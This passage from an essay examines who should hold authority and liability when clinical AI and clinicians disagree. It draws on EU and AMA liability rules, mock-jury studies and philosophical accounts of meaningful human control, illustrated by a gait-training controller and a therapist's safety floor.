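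These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law that took effect that month postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. Meanwhile, manufacturers still have to meet the EU's ordinary rules on medical devices. Some controllers may never come under the AI Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. The LOPES II algorithm, which has fixed steps and bounds, might be one of them.

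Compensation comes under a different law, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but she does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive also makes this easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. From August 2028, breaching the oversight duties in Article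 14 might count as breaking a mandatory safety rule, which would help patients claim compensation.

Two other provisions would matter in the walking case. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured patient, so terms like those in Utah would not protect it. It also cannot pay her less because someone else, such as a therapist who reacted slowly, contributed to the injury, though it can later try to recover part of the money from that person or the hospital. Each country's own law still governs negligence claims against therapists and hospitals.

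### The American Medical Association's proposals

In its non-binding framework of 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, ties accountability to authority, control, knowledge and the ability to prevent harm. Kallur quotes the framework's central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA asks providers to define what the AI may do and to review its evidence more strictly when failure would be more serious. A controller would therefore need separate evidence to go below the therapist's floor.

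On 29 October the AMA followed with a document on liability that gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI separate responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when others control much of how it is developed and deployed. The document also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Such clauses can require the customer to cover the vendor's losses, the reverse of the arrangement NSO recommends.

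The AMA's governing body went further on 9 November. Under its new policy, the association will lobby for laws with these effects:

- A physician would not be liable for harm from an AI product that she used as intended.
- She would not be liable for choosing not to use an AI tool, or for declining its recommendation.
- The vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable when a defective product harms a patient.
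- A hospital, insurer or other organisation would be responsible for harmful errors if it had required the use of the product.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data and limitations.

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA wants to protect physicians who decline AI advice, and Bettelheim reports most of the rest of the AMA's position. This position is a considerable change from 2023, when the AMA wanted to limit physicians' liability but keep existing approaches to malpractice, according to Medscape's *AMA*.

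The proposals suit the case of the therapist who could not stop the controller, because the people who built and configured it had control. They are harder to defend when a physician carelessly rejects good advice, for example by dismissing a correct warning about a dangerous dose without reading it. In that case the software has no defect, so the patient has no claim against the vendor. If the law also protected the physician, the patient might have no claim against anyone. A narrower law could protect physicians who had a reasonable basis for rejecting the advice, and it would need to specify who must prove that they had one.

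The AMA also represents the physicians its policy would protect. TechTarget reports that in August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society said physicians are still ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect their patients' goals. That statement is compatible with the AMA's policy, because a physician can be accountable for a decision without being liable for a hidden fault in the software. But a broad liability shield would remove one of the usual consequences of deciding badly. Other groups have interests of their own. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, while the device makers' association opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

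### Experiments with mock jurors

In American malpractice trials, a jury usually decides whether the clinician was negligent, and researchers have tested how AI affects that judgement. In a study published in 2025, a team led by researchers at Brown University gave 1,334 American adults accounts of lawsuits against a radiologist, one for missing bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other for missing a cancer. Some read that AI had found the abnormality, some that AI had also missed it, and some that no AI was involved.

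Participants blamed the radiologist more when AI had found what the radiologist missed. In the bleeding case, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if AI had detected the bleed, compared with about half if AI had also missed it. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

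AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that information about the software's errors reduced this effect. The relevant figure is the false discovery rate, the share of the software's alarms that are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 68% of its alarms would be false. A juror who knows this can see why a careful radiologist might disagree with an alarm.

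A 2026 experiment by researchers from Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall tested whether the radiologist's way of working also matters. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who declared a suspected stroke patient's brain scan normal although AI had flagged a bleed. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible damage, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist first interpreted it alone and then looked again with the AI result.

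About three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist read the images once, and just over half did when the radiologist read them twice. The radiologist rejected the same correct warning in both versions. Participants may have taken the second reading as a sign of care, although it did not help the patient.

Another experiment, on drug dosing, is closer to the question of safety limits. Alexander Stremitzer and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected AI advice on a chemotherapy dose, in a case where the patient was then harmed. Stremitzer explains in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that participants judged physicians more favourably when they accepted the advice, especially when the AI had recommended the standard dose. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, physicians who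 rejected the advice and gave the standard dose gained no clear protection.

### Whether fear of a lawsuit favours the machine

These results give radiologists a reason to follow the machine. If AI flags a scan that looks normal and the radiologist wrongly dismisses the warning, the mistake could lead to a lawsuit that is hard to defend. If the radiologist agrees and the alarm is false, the patient has another scan and probably never sues. One of the researchers points out in Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that unnecessary tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise the cost of care for everyone.

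The pressure could be different for a therapist at her floor, because following the controller to 30% means less protection against a fall, whereas following an alarm on a scan is the cautious choice. Jurors in the radiology experiments may have blamed the radiologist for ignoring a warning, whether or not it came from a machine. If so, they might also blame a therapist who gave up her own limit to follow the controller. A fall is also easier to trace to her decision than a slow recovery after too much support, so fear of a lawsuit would probably make her keep the floor.

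The dose experiment is evidence against this, since participants did not clearly favour physicians who kept to the standard dose. But none of these experiments included a limit the clinician had set for the particular patient, or a machine that acted without approval. Researchers could test both with the same method, by varying whether the therapist had approved 30%, had only a stop button or had no control.

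Participants in these studies read short accounts, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and lawyers for both sides and have to agree with each other. Stremitzer warns that liability also depends on those dynamics. Most malpractice claims never reach a verdict, although lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess what a jury would do. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of the pressure on clinicians than of its size.

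Clinicians can respond without simply obeying the system. The double-reading result suggests that they may be blamed less if they record their own independent judgement, even if it turns out to be wrong. If a therapist enters her own estimate before she sees the controller's, as suggested earlier to keep her in practice, that record might also help her in court. A note explaining why she chose her floor might help too.

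### What patients and clinicians say they want

Opinion surveys suggest that many patients want a person in charge. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults, published in 2023, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment.

In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked about 2,700 people to imagine choosing between a human specialist and a clinic that used AI for the diagnosis. Just over half (53%) chose the human. Participants were more likely to choose the AI if they read that their own doctor considered it more accurate. Many people apparently have no fixed view about AI and rely on a doctor they trust.

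In a 2026 AMA survey, 81% of physicians reported using AI at work, about twice the share in 2023, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. That figure is weak evidence of how much authority physicians would give AI, since a physician who lets it draft her notes may not want it to exceed her dose limit.

Such answers are weak evidence of what patients will do. Someone who says they are uncomfortable with the robot may accept it when the alternative is a three-month wait, and someone who was happy with it may sue after a fall. The wording is also ambiguous, since "relying on AI" could mean anything from getting a second opinion to letting a machine override the doctor. Courts have even less reason to follow surveys, because they decide whether a clinician met a professional standard or whether a product was defective, and a patient's general preference for human doctors doesn't settle either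 question.

A clinic could learn more from real choices. Before treatment, it could explain the difference between a controller that never goes below the therapist's floor and one that prompts her for approval before doing so, let patients choose between them, and record whether they changed their minds after a few sessions.

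## Arguments for an accountable human, and the replies

A court can make a manufacturer pay for harm even if nobody was careless, but many doctors and philosophers think a person should also be able to explain a treatment, answer for it and change it. They often conclude that a person should have the last word too. That conclusion needs a separate defence, because someone can answer for a machine without approving each of its actions.

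### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap, as Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines it, is a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. A moral agent is someone who can understand right and wrong and answer for her actions. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the gap in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007 about weapons that choose their own targets. Applied to a controller that treats patients, the argument runs:

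1. When a treatment harms a patient, someone should be able to answer for the harm.
2. It is fair to hold a person responsible only for what she could foresee and control.
3. Nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning machine will do.
4. The machine cannot answer for the harm either, because it cannot understand blame or suffer a penalty.
5. If the machine has the last word, there may be harm that nobody can answer for. A person should therefore have the last word.

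*An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems*, an essay on the Becker's Hospital Review website, argues that patients trust doctors partly because they can sue them, report them to a licensing board or ask a hospital to review their right to practise. All of these remedies need an identifiable person or body to act against. The essay concludes that some decisions should stay with people however capable AI becomes.

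The reply is that hospitals and manufacturers can answer for the harm. A hospital cannot predict which patient will react badly to a drug, but it can explain why it uses the drug and what precautions it took. It can do the same for a controller, because it could foresee the kind of harm even if not when it would occur. Liu and Liu propose two documents that would give whoever signs them something definite to answer for. One lists what a system may do and under which conditions. The other links that authority to evidence from where the system is used, and states the remaining risks.

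The premise that nobody can foresee the machine's behaviour is also false for some controllers. The LOPES II algorithm follows fixed rules, so an engineer can work out what it will do with any set of readings.

This reply succeeds only if the hospital and the manufacturer accept responsibility, since otherwise each may blame the other. The argument is therefore a good reason to decide who is accountable before the first patient uses the controller, but it does not show that the therapist must be the one accountable or must approve each change.

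### Patients' values

In a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as making diagnoses from written cases. They argue that choosing a treatment is different. Their reasoning, as reported in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), is roughly this:

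1. To choose a treatment is to choose which risks a particular patient should accept.
2. That depends on the patient's goals and circumstances, so there is no single correct answer for AI to find.
3. Someone must answer for the choice, especially when it departs from the guidelines.
4. AI has nothing to lose and cannot take ownership of what happens next.
5. The clinician should therefore own the decision, however accurate AI becomes.

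An invented example shows why accuracy is not enough. Suppose that training below the therapist's floor raises a patient's chance of walking unaided in three months from 40% to 50%, but also raises her chance of a serious fall from 1% to 3%. Let *w* be how many times worse she considers a fall than not walking unaided. The lower support is worth the risk if

0.10 > 0.02 × *w*,

which means that *w* must be less than 5. A patient who badly wants to walk at her daughter's wedding might put *w* at 3 and accept the risk. Another, who lives alone and has already broken a hip, might put it at 8 and refuse. The controller could predict both risks perfectly and still not know which patient should train at 30%.

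The American College of Physicians takes a similar view in an ethics paper that it announced in *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026). According to RheumNow, the paper says AI should support, not replace, a physician's independent judgement based on the patient's needs and values.

One reply is that the patient can state her preferences and a clinician can enter them into the system. Every patient could answer the same questions, and the software could apply the answers consistently. A therapist who has not asked about a patient's preferences may guess wrongly, or set the limit according to her own fear of falls. But a questionnaire may miss something important, and a patient may change her mind after talking the risk through with someone.

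Both the argument and the reply support the patient's authority more than the therapist's or the machine's. If the patient understands the risk and wants less support, the therapist has a reason to lower the floor. If the therapist set the floor at 50% without asking, she can't defend it by appealing to the patient's values.

Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. A signature on a recommendation she has barely read would not count, so many approval procedures would fail this condition. They expect clinicians with a stake to weigh the options differently, though having a stake may make them more careful or only more afraid of a lawsuit.

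### What the clinician knows

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers monitoring without treatment, because the patient seems stable and a bad experience with these drugs has left him worried about bleeding. The evidence on treating such small clots is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

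The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, while the doctor can observe him and hear about his fears. Pozzi and colleagues think this makes it too hasty to treat the system as the expert. They discuss recommendations, but their point also suggests an argument about limits:

1. Clinicians learn things about a patient that a controller does not measure.
2. They sometimes set a limit because of what they have learned.
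3. A controller that passes the limit on its own estimate acts without that knowledge.
4. It should therefore stay within the limit until someone who knows the reason for it agrees to a change.

A clinician's limit may also reflect habit or fear of blame. The Swiss therapists often chose quite different assistance for the same child, and many physicians kept old defibrillator settings after a trial supported better ones. *Automatic versus manual tuning of robot-assisted gait training* cites the subjectivity of therapists' decisions as one reason to automate the choice. If a clinician can always defend her limit by appealing to knowledge she cannot put into words, nobody can show that the limit is wrong.

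Pozzi and colleagues cite the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, who accept that a doctor's practical know-how can excuse her from following a superior AI system, but expect her to justify not following it. A clinic could apply a milder version by recording a reason next to each limit. A therapist who reads "Knee gave way on Tuesday" knows what to check before she changes the limit, while one who reads "Usual setting" knows that the limit may need review. A missing reason is only weak evidence against a limit, because experienced clinicians sometimes notice danger before they can say what is wrong.

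The reply justifies reviewing limits more often, but not letting the controller override them. A controller that receives only the number 50 has no information about whether the clinician chose it out of habit or because the patient nearly fell on Tuesday.

### Explaining and changing the treatment

Patients may also need someone to talk to about a treatment. Pozzi and colleagues connect accountability with being able to reconstruct, for the patient, the reasons behind the treatment. They also mention World Health Organization guidance that clinicians should be able to override AI decisions. Together, these ideas suggest the following argument:

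1. A patient is entitled to know why she is getting a treatment and to ask for a different one.
2. She therefore needs access to someone who understands the reasons and has the power to change the treatment.
3. A controller cannot discuss an objection that it has no means of measuring, such as "I feel unsafe today".
4. A person with the necessary understanding and power must therefore be available.

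The strongest reply is that a machine can sometimes display a better explanation of its decisions than a clinician can give. A fixed-rule controller could show "error below the lower bound for three steps, support reduced by 10 points", which is more precise than a therapist's remark that the patient looked ready. Patients can also adjust some devices themselves. They can suspend the epilepsy stimulator with a magnet, and iLet users can choose a glucose target.

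Explanations are less reliable when the machine has learned its behaviour from data. Pozzi and colleagues note that researchers doubt whether after-the-fact explanations improve users' understanding, and that some may give a false sense of justification. But a clinician is no help if she understands the machine no better than the patient does. For example, a therapist who sees only "30%" on a screen can change the setting but cannot explain it.

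The timing of the explanation can vary. A clinician can explain a burst of brain stimulation at the next appointment, but a lower walking floor before the session, while the patient can still refuse. The argument therefore supports access to a person with authority, but does not require that person to approve every adjustment.

### The cost of withholding better treatment

If machines make better decisions, insisting on a human decision may harm patients. This is the concern behind the *JAMA* viewpoint by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, described earlier. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, they also expect AI's lead to last, partly because doctors will lose skill. The argument has these steps:

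1. Patients should get the treatment that is likely to be best for them.
2. For some decisions, AI alone chooses better than clinicians do, with or without AI.
3. If clinicians always have the last word, they will sometimes replace a better choice with a worse one.
4. Giving clinicians the last word on those decisions therefore harms patients.

Pozzi and colleagues report a related reason for deferring to AI, offered by the philosopher Thomas Grote and the neuroscientist Philipp Berens. If a clinician and an algorithm disagree with similar confidence, and the algorithm has learned from several experts, it seems reasonable to follow the algorithm, because doing so gives the experts' judgement more weight than one clinician's.

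Pozzi and colleagues respond that researchers often overstate AI's accuracy, and that a treatment can be accurate in the narrow sense and still wrong for the patient. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform people using AI on complex reasoning tasks, but adds that the studies showing this do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. The case for letting AI act alone is weaker still for safety limits, since no trial has shown that patients do better when a controller can override a limit.

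But if a trial did show that patients do worse when therapists have the last word, accountability alone would not justify keeping the limit. Suppose 10,000 patients a year trained on robots, and the therapists' last word led to two more bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. Twenty people a year would be worse off because of the rule. The hospital would have to explain to them why having an accountable person was worth that harm, and doctors' preference would be a poor reason.

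In a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, 99% of respondents said physicians should have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, EMARKETER reports. None wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. Physicians know the work well, but they also have an interest in keeping that authority, and their answers don't show that patients benefit from it.

Even after a favourable trial, the hospital could correct the limit, as one clinic did with its patients' defibrillators, instead of letting the controller set its own limits. This works when the better limit is the same for most patients, but less well if the right limit changes from minute to minute.

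### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. Her blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Tom Lawton and colleagues make a similar point about the law, calling clinicians "liability sinks" when they end up liable for harm that an AI system helped to cause. The argument against giving clinicians a nominal last word can be set out as follows:

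1. It is fair to blame a person only for what she could understand and control.
2. Clinicians often approve a machine's output without enough time, information or authority to check it.
3. If the blame goes to whoever had the last word, it will fall on clinicians for faults they had no fair chance of finding.
4. A nominal last word therefore makes the clinician a scapegoat, and does little to protect the patient.

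Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to reassure the patient and document her reasons, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon objects that this makes overworked doctors ultimately responsible for the software's safety.

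Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, goes further and describes human oversight as more symbolic reassurance than real protection, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce it to cursory approval. The mammography and language-model experiments support the concern about automation bias, though the intensive-care doctors stopped most of the extreme doses.

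A defender of human oversight can reply that these are reasons to give clinicians real control. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary with four conditions for this. In the walking session, they would mean roughly the following:

- **Knowledge:** the therapist knows what the controller measures and how a slipped sensor would affect it.
- **Time:** she has longer than a few steps to assess a proposed change.
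- **Authority:** she can reject the change without her manager's permission.
- **Ability to intervene:** her floor holds, or her stop button works quickly enough to prevent a fall.

If the hospital cannot provide these conditions, it should not blame the therapist as though it had. It could remove the unfairness by taking formal responsibility itself, but the patient would be no safer. A floor that the controller cannot go below would still protect the patient, and it would give the therapist control over at least one thing she may have to answer for.

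### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person can be in the loop without being in control, for example if her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

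**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so its behaviour would change if either did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

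A controller can also appear to respect a floor by accident. If the therapist sets a floor of 50% support and the patient needs 60% throughout the session, support can stay above the floor even if the controller isn't tracking it. The test is whether the controller would hold support at 50% if its own estimate of the patient's need fell to 30%, and at 55% if the therapist raised the floor to that level because the patient felt dizzy.

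A simple clamp passes this test, but it tracks only the number the therapist entered. If she chose 50% because of a weak knee and the knee has since recovered, the clamp will keep enforcing a floor that is no longer needed, so she has to keep the number up to date. A clamp can also enforce a bad floor. This is consistent with the theory, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system under meaningful human control may still pursue the wrong goal.

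The theory also doesn't specify whose reasons matter. They could be those of the therapist, the designers or lawmakers. A manufacturer could therefore say that a controller that goes down to 30% tracks its designers' aim of helping patients recover. To reject this, one has to draw on the arguments from knowledge and values to explain why the therapist's reasons matter more here, for instance because the therapist has examined the patient and discussed the risk with her.

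**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or can understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person also understands that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

People can be responsible for an outcome they could not prevent at the time if an earlier decision of theirs led to it. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a therapist who cannot stop a sudden drop to 30% may still be responsible if she knew the controller ignored floors and switched it on anyway. If the manufacturer hid this from her, the manufacturer is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to let users check whether a system will allow them to do what they ought to do.

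Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the engineers know that the knee sensor sometimes slips but assume that therapists are responsible for noticing. The therapists accept that responsibility but believe the controller detects a slipped sensor. Tracing fails here because no one both understands the fault and feels responsible for catching it. A training session on the sensor's faults could fix this without changing the controller.

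The table applies both conditions to three ways of treating the 50% floor.

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The controller cannot pass the floor | Satisfied, if the therapist keeps the floor up to date | Satisfied, if she understands the controller and knows she answers for the setting |
| The controller can pass the floor without telling her | Not satisfied for her reasons | Satisfied only if someone at the hospital or manufacturer understands this and knows they must answer for it |
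| The controller can go down to 40% under conditions that she and the patient agreed beforehand | Satisfied, if it recognises those conditions reliably | Satisfied, if she understands how it recognises them and accepts responsibility |

In the last arrangement, the agreed conditions might be that the harness is tight and two separate sensors give the same reading. The controller then goes below 50% with permission, so the therapist has replaced a single number with a more detailed limit. Meaningful human control is compatible with a lot of automation, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also conclude about weapons. They say people can achieve such control partly by changing the machine's surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. A harness does something similar in rehabilitation by making the controller's mistakes less dangerous.

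The theory sets no standard for how reliably a system must track someone's reasons. A controller that recognised the agreed conditions 99% of the time might be reliable enough for a patient in a harness but far too unreliable for a drug that can stop the heart.

### Mistakes, malfunctions and real disagreements

A controller and a therapist may differ because one of them has simply made an error. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, separate such errors from real disagreements with an example of three patients who may have breast cancer:

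- The doctor copies down the first patient's earlier treatment wrongly, and the AI has it right. This is a mistake by the doctor.
- The AI reports late-stage cancer in the second patient because it has misread her images. This is a malfunction.
- The doctor finds no cancer in the third patient, while the AI finds an early stage of the disease. The doctor can see how the AI reached its result and is not certain enough to dismiss it. This is a disagreement.

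For the first two patients, whichever side did not make the error should prevail once it is found. In the walking session, a slipped sensor is a malfunction, and a therapist who reads another patient's chart makes a mistake. If the sensor and the chart are both correct, the therapist may still think that 30% carries too much risk. Checking the equipment will not settle that disagreement. It may be unclear at first which kind of conflict has occurred, so the check has to come before any rule about who prevails.

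Kempt and colleagues give the doctor the final decision, which they call her "prerogative to be wrong", because only she can take responsibility for it. But she must give reasons for rejecting a reasonable AI diagnosis, just as she would for rejecting a colleague's second opinion. If she and the AI agree on a wrong diagnosis, she is still responsible, but Kempt and colleagues think she may deserve less blame because she used the best knowledge and technology available.

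They accept that this puts some burden of justification on the doctor, and they recognize the danger that doctors may hesitate to suggest a rare diagnosis if they know the AI can contradict them, or may let the AI go first and adjust their own diagnosis to match. A duty to give reasons could strengthen both tendencies if doctors had to justify only their disagreements, because agreeing would save paperwork. A hospital could reduce this problem by asking for a short reason whether the doctor agrees or disagrees with the AI.

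The proposal works best for diagnosis, where a doctor has time to read and consider the AI's result. A controller may act within seconds, so the therapist has to give her reasons earlier, when she sets the floor.

### Four rules for settling a disagreement

If the clinician and the machine disagree, the decision could go to the clinician, the machine, whichever of the two is more cautious, or a second clinician. The table shows the result under each rule if the controller estimated 30% and the therapist's floor were 50%.

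| Who prevails | Level of support | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician | 50% | It is clear who answers for the decision | She may reject a correct estimate |
| The machine | 30% | It is fast and prevents wrongful refusals | A faulty estimate also prevails |
| The more cautious | 50%, if falls are the main danger | It needs no judgement about who is more reliable | Each side may be cautious about a different danger |
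| A second clinician | Either, or something else | It brings in more expertise | It takes time and may add a third opinion |

**The clinician prevails.** Many guidelines require that a person be able to overrule AI, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that they lack criteria for when to do so. A clinician may then overrule a reliable system simply because she dislikes algorithms. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after someone overrode a computerised safety system. The crash is a good warning against overriding a machine that blocks a dangerous action, but it doesn't support letting a machine override a clinician's safety limit, because there the limit is the safety system.

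**Letting the machine prevail** when it disagrees with the clinician can work well if the machine is much more accurate and its errors are no worse than the clinician's. But as the earlier disagreement calculation showed, even a more accurate machine can be wrong most of the times it proposes going below a floor that most patients need. The rule also discards the clinician's knowledge whenever it conflicts with the machine's.

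**The more cautious prevails.** This rule often gives no answer, because each option can reduce a different risk. For the patient with the blood clot, full treatment reduces the risk from the clot, while monitoring reduces the risk of bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the doctor and the AI may both be acting to avoid risk. Giving less insulin protects against low glucose but not high glucose. In the walking session, 50% reduces the risk of falls but may slow recovery. A hospital using this rule must first decide which harm it most wants to avoid.

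**A second clinician decides.** Kempt and Nagel proposed this rule for diagnosis in a separate paper. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and a machine cannot. But Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion could delay urgent treatment for a clot, and that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. The second doctor may also share the first doctor's biases. In rehabilitation there is usually time to ask a colleague, but the Swiss study suggests the answer could depend heavily on which colleague is available.

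None of these rules helps when the clinician and the machine make the same mistake. Pozzi and colleagues cite research that calls this "false confirmation", because the machine's agreement can make the clinician more confident in her wrong judgment. Some checks, such as a dose ceiling or a review of randomly chosen cases, therefore have to apply whether or not the two disagree.

Pozzi and colleagues reject any single rule for disagreements between the doctor and the AI. They recommend treating a disagreement as information, which could lead the doctor to look for more evidence, repeat a test or change her plan. In their example, she might choose a short course of blood thinners, a compromise between the AI's full dose and her own plan to give none. But a compromise is not always safer. If a patient needs 10 units of a drug and a faulty sensor leads the controller to compute 30, the halfway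 dose of 20 is still twice the right amount.

This case-by-case approach suits a doctor with time to think, but a controller has to do something while the clinicians decide. In the walking session, the controller could hold the support at 50% and alert the therapist, who can stop the treadmill. Holding an insulin dose or an oxygen level at its limit could be dangerous if nobody answered the alert. For those treatments, the clinician who sets the limit should decide beforehand how long the device may stay at that limit and whom it should call next.
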